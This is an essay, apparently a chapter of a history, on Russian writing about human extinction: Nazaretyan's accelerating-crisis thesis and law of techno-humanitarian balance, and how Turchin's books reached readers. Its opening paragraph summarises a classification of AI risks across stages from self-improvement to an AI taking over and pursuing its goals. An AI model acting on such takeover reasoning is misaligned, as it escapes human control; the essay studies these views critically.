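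Turchin and Denkenberger's 2018 classification of AI risks gives some idea of how Turchin's argument had changed. It includes catastrophes before an AI starts to improve itself, while it is gaining power, and after it has taken over and begun to carry out its goals. Some of these dangers no longer depend on an intelligence explosion, which partly answers people who doubt that one will happen. The classification also treats safety as a different task at each stage of development, so a single design for a Friendly AI would not be enough.

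Turchin developed the scale with Denkenberger, who belonged to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how to feed people if harvests fail around the world. One of the orange entries is a large global shortfall in agriculture, which a regional nuclear war or several simultaneous bouts of extreme weather might cause. Such a shortfall would leave most of humanity alive, so it would not be a global catastrophe by the definition in *Futurology*.

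## Nazaretyan's account of a mid-century crisis

In *Nonlinear Future*, Akop Nazaretyan (1948–2019) began with the history of life and society over about four billion years, whereas Turchin began with lists of hazards. Nazaretyan thought that this history had passed through crises at shorter and shorter intervals, and that the series would end, one way or another, in this century.

Nazaretyan was a psychologist and philosopher who edited the journal in which Medvedev had reviewed Pride and Korotayev's collection. The title page of *Nonlinear Future* names the Institute of Oriental Studies of the Russian Academy of Sciences, where he worked, and "Russia 2045", a movement that the media entrepreneur Dmitry Itskov founded in 2011 to achieve immortality by technical means. The movement aimed to transfer a person's mind into an artificial brain by about 2035 and to give people hologram-like bodies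 by 2045. The book therefore had links with both academia and transhumanism, as *Structure* did, although Nazaretyan was more interested in violence than in ageing.

### Crises from within

Nazaretyan (2018) set out his argument in English in *The Polyfurcation Century*. He attributed the great crises to what he called delayed dysfunction. A species or a society finds a way of life that works and expands, damaging its surroundings as it grows. Eventually the methods that once sustained it make its situation worse. He pointed out that 7.5 million hunter-gatherers were enough to wipe out most of the world's large animals. Farming later fed far more people from the same land, but it required a more complex society.

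He thought events could have gone otherwise at each such point. Synergetics uses the word "attractor" for a state towards which a system tends, and he described three. The system can collapse, it can stop developing and slowly decay, or it can become more complex and stabilize again at a higher level. He called the coming turning point a polyfurcation, a bifurcation with more than two possible outcomes.

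The first outcome is a collapse this century, which would put history on its "descending branch". The decline might take anything from a few days to thousands of years, and would leave the Earth as lifeless as the Moon. In the second, people would retreat into virtual reality and civilisation would stagnate. The third is the spread of intelligence beyond the Earth, probably in a partly mechanical form. Nazaretyan did not find this prospect idyllic, and wrote that progress had never led from worse to better but was only the alternative to destruction.

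Nazaretyan's worst outcome, a lifeless Earth, is more extreme than a global catastrophe in *Futurology*. It also allows for a very slow decline that no single event explains. He expected that most people would hardly notice its start.

### The acceleration claim

The mid-century date comes from adding up intervals that keep shrinking. Suppose, for illustration, that each interval between transitions is a third as long as the one before. If the first lasts *a* years, the total is *a* + *a*/3 + *a*/9 and so on, which never exceeds 1.5*a*. An endless series of transitions would then fit into a limited time, and the mid-century date is when that time ends.

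The time left before the limit shrinks by the same factor at each transition. Graeme Snooks, an Australian economist, used a factor of three in the 1990s. Alexander Panov, a physicist at Moscow State University, listed about twenty transitions, from the origin of life to the late twentieth century, and obtained a factor of about 2.67. A series starting with the first signs of life four billion years ago runs as follows.

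| Transitions so far | Years left, factor of 3 | Years left, factor of 2.67 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 billion | 4 billion |
| 5 | 16 million | 29 million |
| 10 | 68,000 | 217,000 |
| 15 | 280 | 1,600 |
| 20 | 1 | 12 |

The calendar date of the limit is the year of the last transition plus the last interval divided by one less than the factor. Panov's list has an industrial transition in about 1835 and the start of the computer age in about 1950, 115 years apart. With a factor of three, the limit falls 57 years after 1950, in 2007. But someone might reasonably date the computer age from 1970, just before the first microprocessors. The interval would then be 135 years and the limit would fall in 2037, so changing one entry by 20 years moves the limit by 30.

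The published dates vary by about as much. Panov put the limit at around 2004, which has already passed. Korotayev (2018), in *Сингулярность XXI века в контексте Большой истории* (*The Twenty-First Century Singularity in the Context of Big History*), got 2027 by fitting a slightly different curve to Panov's list, and 2029 from a list that Kurzweil had used. Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, expected the turning point near the middle of the century. The calculation can at most support a rough claim about the next few decades.

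### Which transitions count

The choice of which events to list may create the pattern. People remember the recent past in more detail, so an author may list the steam engine and the computer separately but put a hundred million years of evolution into one entry. If he picks roughly as many events from the last hundred years as from the last thousand, and as many again from the last ten thousand, the intervals between events will shrink regularly whatever really happened. An author in the year 1500 might have found that history converged on the sixteenth century. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who found a similar convergence on about 2040, suggested that it might simply reflect how human memory allocates space to past events.

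Nazaretyan answered that Australian, Russian and American researchers had reached the same result independently, from different sources and with different mathematics. This makes deliberate selection unlikely. But all of them were looking back from the same period, so they could share the bias that Schmidhuber described without having read one another. A better test would be to set a rule for what counts as a transition before looking at the dates.

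Some acceleration is undoubtedly real. Stone tools changed little over hundreds of thousands of years, while tools have changed greatly since 1800. But the date depends on the regular ratio, which is doubtful.

Nazaretyan also inferred from the apparent regularity of the transitions that their causes lay mainly within life and society, since meteorites, eruptions and changes of climate come at irregular times. The extinction of the dinosaurs is an awkward case for this view, because it is one of Panov's transitions and most geologists attribute it to an asteroid. Nazaretyan could reply that an asteroid does most harm when life is already in difficulty, but the timing of the transition would still have depended on the asteroid.

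Even if the regular ratio is correct, it does not follow that there will be a crisis. *Глобальное общество как точка сингулярности* (*Global Society as a Singularity Point*), an essay that refers to both Panov and Nazaretyan, points out that the rate of change cannot become infinite, so something must happen either to society or to the processes themselves. The processes may just slow down, as population growth did. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues found that world population fitted a curve that became infinite on 13 November 2026. The growth rate peaked within the decade and has since fallen by more than half without a catastrophe, mainly because people chose to have fewer children.

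Korotayev, who reviewed *Nonlinear Future*, accepted the regularity but thought the limit more likely to mark the point after which global development begins to slow. This is a serious problem for Nazaretyan, because Korotayev agreed with him about the data and did not find a crisis in it.

### Power and restraint

Nazaretyan's other main idea, the "law of techno-humanitarian balance", does not depend on the date. It holds that the more powerful a society's technology is, the better its members must restrain their aggression if the society is to survive. In the symbols he used elsewhere, a society's internal stability is roughly proportional to *R*/*T*, where *R* is the quality of its moral and legal regulation and *T* is the power of its technology. Better technology also protects a society from outside threats such as droughts and foreign enemies, but it makes the society more vulnerable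 to its own members.

He gave the example of a hill people in Indochina who acquired American carbines during the Vietnam War. According to the account he repeated, they killed off the game within a few years and then shot one another, and the survivors left the hills. Their customs had been enough to control the use of weaker weapons. He thought that many flourishing societies had destroyed themselves in similar ways, and that the ones that adapted their values in time had survived and continued human history.

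Nazaretyan's statistical evidence is what he called the bloodshed ratio, the average number of killings in a given period divided by the population. He argued that this ratio had fallen unevenly but persistently over the long run, even though weapons had improved and people lived closer together. He credited the sociologist Norbert Elias with showing this first, in the 1930s, and cited later work by the archaeologist Lawrence Keeley and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Keeley calculated that if people in the twentieth century had died in war at the rate typical of tribal societies, war would have killed about two billion, some twenty times the actual number. Nazaretyan added that in the 2000s fewer people died each year from all kinds of violence than from suicide.

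Nassim Taleb's essay *The "Long Peace" Is a Statistical Illusion*, the first item in Nazaretyan's reference list, attacks this sort of evidence. The sizes of wars roughly follow a power law, so the average over a quiet period is a poor guide to the true average. The next war may outweigh all the peaceful decades. Taleb's objection is strong against conclusions from the period since 1945, but weaker against Keeley's comparison, which covers a century with two world wars.

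A falling ratio also fits other explanations. For example, states with police and courts may have reduced killing for reasons that have little to do with the power of weapons. To test his law, Nazaretyan would have needed a measure of restraint that did not depend on whether the society survived. Otherwise, any society that collapses can be called unbalanced afterwards, and no case could disprove the law.

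The observation selection effect also applies here. If societies with powerful weapons survive only when they become less violent, anyone alive to study the record will find that restraint has kept pace with weapons so far, even if it fails a year later.

### The silence of the cosmos

Nazaretyan used the law to explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. He saw no physical limit to what intelligence could eventually control, so an old civilisation ought to be visible. Since none is, he suggested that nearly all civilisations acquire power faster than restraint and destroy themselves, and that perhaps only one ever survives.

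He also said that his own scenarios had once agreed with Rees's even odds for civilisation in this century. The two claims are hard to reconcile, because if civilisations usually fail at this stage, an even chance is far too high for ours unless we have some advantage over the others. The silence may instead mean that life or intelligence hardly ever arises, in which case the difficult step is behind us and the silence is no evidence about the dangers ahead. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that, given how little anyone knows about the origin of life, there is a substantial chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

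Panov had discussed the same question in *Универсальная эволюция и проблема поиска внеземного разума (SETI)* (*Universal Evolution and the Problem of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, 2008), probably the Russian book from these years most similar to *Nonlinear Future*. He connected his list of transitions with the lifetime of civilisations, and argued that any that survived the turning point would have had to become unusually humane. The book is mainly about evolution and the search for other minds, and he considers human extinction as one possible outcome.

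### Weapons, biology and AI

Nazaretyan considered nuclear war much less likely than in the 1950s and 1960s, because people had adapted to the danger. He cited as evidence that nuclear testing had been limited and that the nuclear powers had not used their weapons against one another. He saw the testing agreements as a new kind of coalition, formed against a shared danger rather than an enemy. But he put the death toll of Cold War conflicts at up to 25 million, and he worried that the line between war and peace was disappearing.

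Nazaretyan took his view of newer weapons from Bill Joy's article in *Wired*. He argued that only a state can build missiles and warheads, whereas newer technologies become cheaper every day and reach fanatics or "simply oafs". Turchin feared much the same thing.

Nazaretyan also worried about the "genetic burden". As fewer children die and people live longer, harmful mutations that natural selection would once have removed can accumulate. He thought this supported his date for the turning point, though he expected new technology to solve the problem. The support is weak, because mutations accumulate over many generations and fewer than two separated his book from the middle of the century.

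Nazaretyan gives AI no special place in his account. He mentioned combinations of people and machines as a likely condition of moving into space, but he did not describe a self-improving AI with goals of its own. His law is about whether people restrain themselves in using their tools, so it does not readily apply to a machine that acts on its own. Extending the law to such a machine would require counting the machine's goals as part of *R*, which raises Yudkowsky's problem of how to make an AI friendly.

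The 42 references in *The Polyfurcation Century* include Kurzweil, Joy and Rees, but nothing by Turchin, Bostrom or Yudkowsky. This is only weak evidence about *Nonlinear Future*, since a short article has room for fewer sources than a book. But it suggests that Nazaretyan did not consider their work necessary to his case even in 2018, when all three had been writing on extinction for a decade or more.

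### Two remedies

Turchin treated the dangers as many separate mechanisms and hoped that a well-designed AI might control them all. Nazaretyan thought that new technology could overcome most particular dangers, including shortages of energy and other resources, but that each solution would create new ones. He saw the main threat in people's minds, especially in the habit of uniting against a common enemy. That habit once limited violence within a tribe or a state by directing it outwards, but he thought modern weapons had made it too dangerous to keep.

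He therefore wanted people to find solidarity in a common cause. His evidence was an experiment that Muzafer Sherif and colleagues ran in 1954 at a summer camp in Robbers Cave State Park, Oklahoma. They divided 22 boys into two groups and had them compete, and the groups soon became hostile. Contact alone did not help, but relations improved when the boys had to cooperate on shared problems, such as restoring the camp's water supply. The experiment supports the idea that a common task can replace a common enemy. However, the boys had much in common to begin with, and their tasks took hours and had visible results, unlike the work of preventing a disaster that may never happen.

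Nazaretyan proposed an international network of clubs and public universities to teach the history of the universe, global forecasting and humanity's common fate. He thought the network would take about half a year to organise, and the full campaign would start a year after that. He also wanted advisers to show politicians that they could win support without appealing to national interests.

This plan has a weakness that follows from Joy's argument, which Nazaretyan himself uses. Education can make the average person less violent, but when weapons are cheap, the least restrained people matter most. One in ten million of the world's eight billion people is 800 people, and any one of them might be able to cause a catastrophe if the weapon were powerful and easy to make. Turchin's singleton is meant to deal with these people, but it requires a concentration of power that Nazaretyan's law gives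 good reason to fear.

Nazaretyan also distinguished a menace, which is anything that could do harm, from danger, which depends on how ready people are to meet it. In his account, danger grows when people ignore a menace, but also when they feel doomed and helpless. The way writers describe a risk can therefore affect the danger, and Turchin's figure of around 50 per cent for the chance of extinction could make matters worse if it convinced readers that they were doomed.

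## How far the books reached readers

Turchin's figure of 50 per cent could discourage only people who came across it, and there is little evidence of how many did. Much of that evidence is hard to interpret because people own books they have never read, scholars sometimes cite works they have barely opened, and even careful readers may not change their opinions. Batin and Turchin wrote *Futurology* to make its readers act, so sales and citations would not count as success by their own standard.

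### Copies and reviews

Russian readers could get two of the three books for free. Turchin apparently circulated *Structure* online from 2008, and the full text of *Futurology* is available on a website. Free copies may well have reached more people than printed ones, but there seem to be no download figures for either book.

Sales are also unclear. Russian publishers usually state the print run in the book itself, but the catalogue entries for Turchin's *War and 25 Scenarios* and for *Futurology* omit it, and no figure has been found for the URSS edition of *Structure*. The Lulu edition was printed on demand, so it had no print run. Even a print run would show only how many copies a publisher hoped to sell.

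The URSS edition of *Structure* is the nearest thing to a reprint. The text had probably been free online for two years by 2010, so somebody must have expected demand for paper copies. That may have been Turchin himself, since writers of scholarly books in Russia sometimes help pay for the printing.

Two comparable books received scholarly reviews. Medvedev reviewed Pride and Korotayev's collection, which belonged to the same series as *Structure*, and Korotayev reviewed *Nonlinear Future*. No review or reader rating of *Structure* or *Futurology* seems to have survived online. Many Russian websites of that period have closed, so readers' discussions of the books may have been lost. Academic journals keep their back issues, so the lack of a review there is better evidence that scholars took little notice.

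### Use by Russian scholars

The clearest case of academic use is a five-page paper published in May 2023 from an interdisciplinary conference on linguistics and teaching. Its thirteen references include both *Structure* and *Futurology*. The list is not alphabetical and probably follows the order of citation, which would make *Structure*, listed first, the first work cited. The paper cites the 2010 and 2012 editions, which suggests that no newer ones were in common use.

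The other eleven references suggest why the books were included. Five concern the limits of economic and population growth, among them *The Limits to Growth* (1972) and Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968). Two are by Nazaretyan, including *Nonlinear Future*, and one is the *Risk Management* volume that Malinetsky co-wrote. The rest are a book by Moiseev and two forecasts of the coming century. None is mainly about AI, and neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky appears. Whoever compiled the list apparently valued Turchin and Batin as writers on the crisis of civilisation and was less interested in what the two men considered the main question of futurology.

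The evidence that the books were used in teaching is weaker. A student's presentation about *Futurology* is on the same website as the book's full text. This suggests that somebody used the book in a course, but it does not show that a teacher assigned it, because students often choose their own topics.

One Russian specialist used work that Turchin had published in English. Kefeli (2020), in *Asphatronics*, proposed a new discipline of global security and named it after the Greek word for safety. His introduction draws on a 2019 article about the long-term future of civilisation by Seth Baum and thirteen co-authors, including Turchin. The article describes four classes of future, in which civilisation stays much as it is, suffers a catastrophe, changes course through radical new technology or spreads into space. Kefeli said he would rely mainly on the second and third. His introduction does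 not mention that Turchin had written books on the subject in Russian.

Other Russian authors on AI had good reason to mention the books but did not. In *The Evolution of Artificial Intelligence*, Grinin, Grinin and Grinin (2024) wrote that AI's threat to the future of the human race had "never been the focus of attention" before 2023. This is roughly right if they meant the general public's attention, but *Futurology* had put self-improving AI at the centre of its subject more than a decade earlier. In a note, they attribute the view that AI is the main challenge for humanity to *Singularity Hypotheses*, an English-language collection published in 2012, probably the same year as *Futurology*.

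Distance from Turchin's circle is unlikely to explain this. Leonid Grinin, the first of the three authors, has often written with Korotayev, who co-edited a volume in the same series as *Structure*. However, the reference list is from the second of two linked articles, and the first has its own list.

Grinin and colleagues would probably have disagreed with Turchin and Batin anyway. They called one well-known scientist's fear that AI would eclipse humanity "technological hysteria", and argued that technology does not enslave anyone by itself. They feared instead that governments, corporations and people they called globalists would use it to control everyone else. They expected safety rules to make AI accidents rare and mostly tolerable, as such rules have done for other machines. The obvious reply is Bostrom's point that nobody can improve the rules after an accident that leaves no survivors.

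Malinetsky, Akhromeeva and Toropygina (2025), in *Искусственный интеллект и революция в культуре* (*Artificial Intelligence and the Revolution in Culture*), also cite neither man, although they open with Elon Musk's statement that AI is a fundamental threat to all humanity. For their claim that AI creates new kinds of risk in complex systems, they cite an earlier paper by Malinetsky and other colleagues. They deliberately kept their reference list to 29 items and apologised to anyone who had thought or written something similar, so the omission is weak evidence of whether they knew the books. They may well have known *Structure*, since they mention having helped to produce a series of about forty books on Russia's future at its publisher, URSS.

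The other article of 2025, Malinetsky's essay on the world at a bifurcation point, is a slightly better test, because the journal printed it under a heading that mentions transhumanism and one of the essay's four scenarios is a technological breakthrough in which artificial intelligence or a superhuman might replace people. Malinetsky rejected this scenario and denied that progress was exponential. He discussed Musk and Kurzweil but did not cite Turchin or Batin. When he raised the possibility of extinction, he turned to Moiseev, who had feared that an abrupt change in the climate and the biosphere might leave no place for our species. Moiseev was a member of the Academy of Sciences known for his model of nuclear winter, so a Russian scholar who needed an authority on extinction had little reason to choose a member of the Transhumanist Movement instead.

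Nazaretyan's 2018 article also omits Turchin, which makes four reference lists without him. The sample is small, and two of the four works share an author, which weakens it further. If one in five works on these subjects cited the books, the chance that four works chosen at random would all omit them would be 41 per cent (0.8⁴). If half cited them, the chance would be only about 6 per cent. The lists are therefore compatible with occasional use of the books, but are evidence that they did not become standard references in Russia.

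### Reaching readers abroad

Turchin (2019) wrote on the blog of the Lifeboat Foundation, an American organisation concerned with existential risks, that most work on human extinction was done in the West, especially in the United States, Britain and Sweden. An author who published only in Russian would reach almost none of the people doing it.

The Future of Humanity Institute listed Turchin's *Structure* among its publications, but the entry has only a title, year, publisher and Amazon link. Nothing in it indicates that anyone at Oxford had used the book. The institute also left the title of Bostrom's foreword on its website as "Parenthetical Word", a mistake that a Russian speaker would probably have noticed. Bostrom may have relied on a summary or a draft translation when he wrote the foreword, so his support is weak evidence that his colleagues read the book.

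Turchin later said that his attempts to translate *Structure* into English "didn't work well". The Lulu edition may have been one of these attempts, since the institute's entry gives its title only in English and there was little reason to list a Russian book for Russian readers on Amazon. If so, an English version was on sale, but Turchin was not satisfied with it.

He did not explain what had gone wrong. His English was rough at the time, as the title of his article on the anthropic principle shows, and a good translation of a long book is expensive. English-speaking readers also had less need of the book, because much of its material came from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, whose work they could read in the original. The chapters on how disasters combine had more to offer these readers, but they would have had to get through a great deal of familiar material to find those chapters.

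Articles suited Turchin's material better than books did. An article can present one idea without the background, and journal editors send it to reviewers who know the subject. His piece on the danger of finding an alien AI began as a post on an internet forum and became an article in the *Journal of the British Interplanetary Society* in 2018. The colour scale he designed with Denkenberger appeared the same year in a special issue of *Futures*, edited by a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Many of the issue's fifteen papers came from the centre's first conference on catastrophic risk. The articles got Turchin into the same publications as the field's leading researchers, which the books had not done.

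### Maps instead of chapters

In 2015, Turchin told LessWrong readers that he was concentrating on what he called roadmaps, large one-page diagrams of a subject. He said they had mostly the same content as his written work but drew more interest than plain text. He planned to rearrange his book so that each chapter began with a roadmap, followed by text explaining it.

He gave no figures for this interest, and a diagram may attract people who only glance at it. But the maps left a public record of what readers thought, which the books lack. Readers criticised his 2015 typology in the comments, and he agreed to change it. When readers find a mistake in a printed book, it is too late to correct their copy.

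The rearranged book does not seem to have appeared. But in December 2018 Turchin released a new version of his map of ways to prevent extinction, with a journal article explaining it, *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks*. The map applied the arrangement he had planned for the book's chapters to a single subject. The article argues that there are plenty of ideas for preventing a catastrophe but no good way to choose between them or put them in order. Turchin sorted them into Plan A, meant to prevent a catastrophe, and Plan B, meant to help people survive one. Each plan goes through the same five stages, from analysis, planning and funding to small-scale and then large-scale action. He also proposed judging each method by its chance of success, whether it would be ready in time, what else the effort could have achieved, and the risks it would create.

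### Russian readers who mattered

Turchin said it was important to reach people in Russia because a future catastrophe might well be connected with the country. He thought it combined advanced technology with poor management, a high tolerance of risk and a wish to catch up with the West and China in weapons. He put its rate of air and road accidents at ten times that of developed countries, but he gave no source, and frequent plane crashes are a poor guide to the chance of an accident that kills everyone. He argued more convincingly that good policies in Washington or London may be useless if the catastrophe starts somewhere else.

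If he was right, the most valuable readers of *Structure* would have been Russian engineers, biologists, officers and officials. There is no sign that the book reached many of them. Turchin recorded the reaction of only one such reader, his family friend Aranovich, the geologist. Their conversation changed Turchin's list of dangers but seems to have had less effect on Aranovich's view of his own work.

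In the first issue of his English-language newsletter on Russian news and global risks, Turchin wrote that 90 per cent of his Russian friends could read English and probably knew most of the news already. The newsletter was therefore most useful to foreigners who wanted to know about Russia. Few of these friends would have needed the Russian books either, because most could read Bostrom in English. The books would have made the most difference to Russians who did not read English.

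### Histories of the field

Two of the ten chapters in *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) are histories. One covers the last 75 years using the Doomsday Clock, with which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* shows how close it thinks humanity is to disaster. The other traces work on AI safety from Alan Turing's speculations to an academic discipline. The Russian books are not mentioned in the list of contents or Rees's preface, but only a major influence would be likely to appear in either. The choice of the Clock also favours scientists who campaigned in public and the organisations they founded, so a paperback from a Moscow publisher could have sold well and still have no obvious place in that history.

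### Evidence that anyone changed their mind

The best evidence of influence would be a reader who credited one of the books with a change of opinion or career. There is evidence of roughly this kind for Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). In August 2014, Elon Musk publicly recommended the book while warning that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, though he may already have been worried. No comparable statement about *War and 25 Scenarios*, *Structure* or *Futurology* has come to light.

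Malinetsky and colleagues began their article with a later quotation from Musk, an American businessman, to tell Russian readers that AI could threaten humanity. They chose Musk though they may have seen Turchin's translation of Bostrom on the Kurdyumov website, since Kurdyumov had headed their institute.
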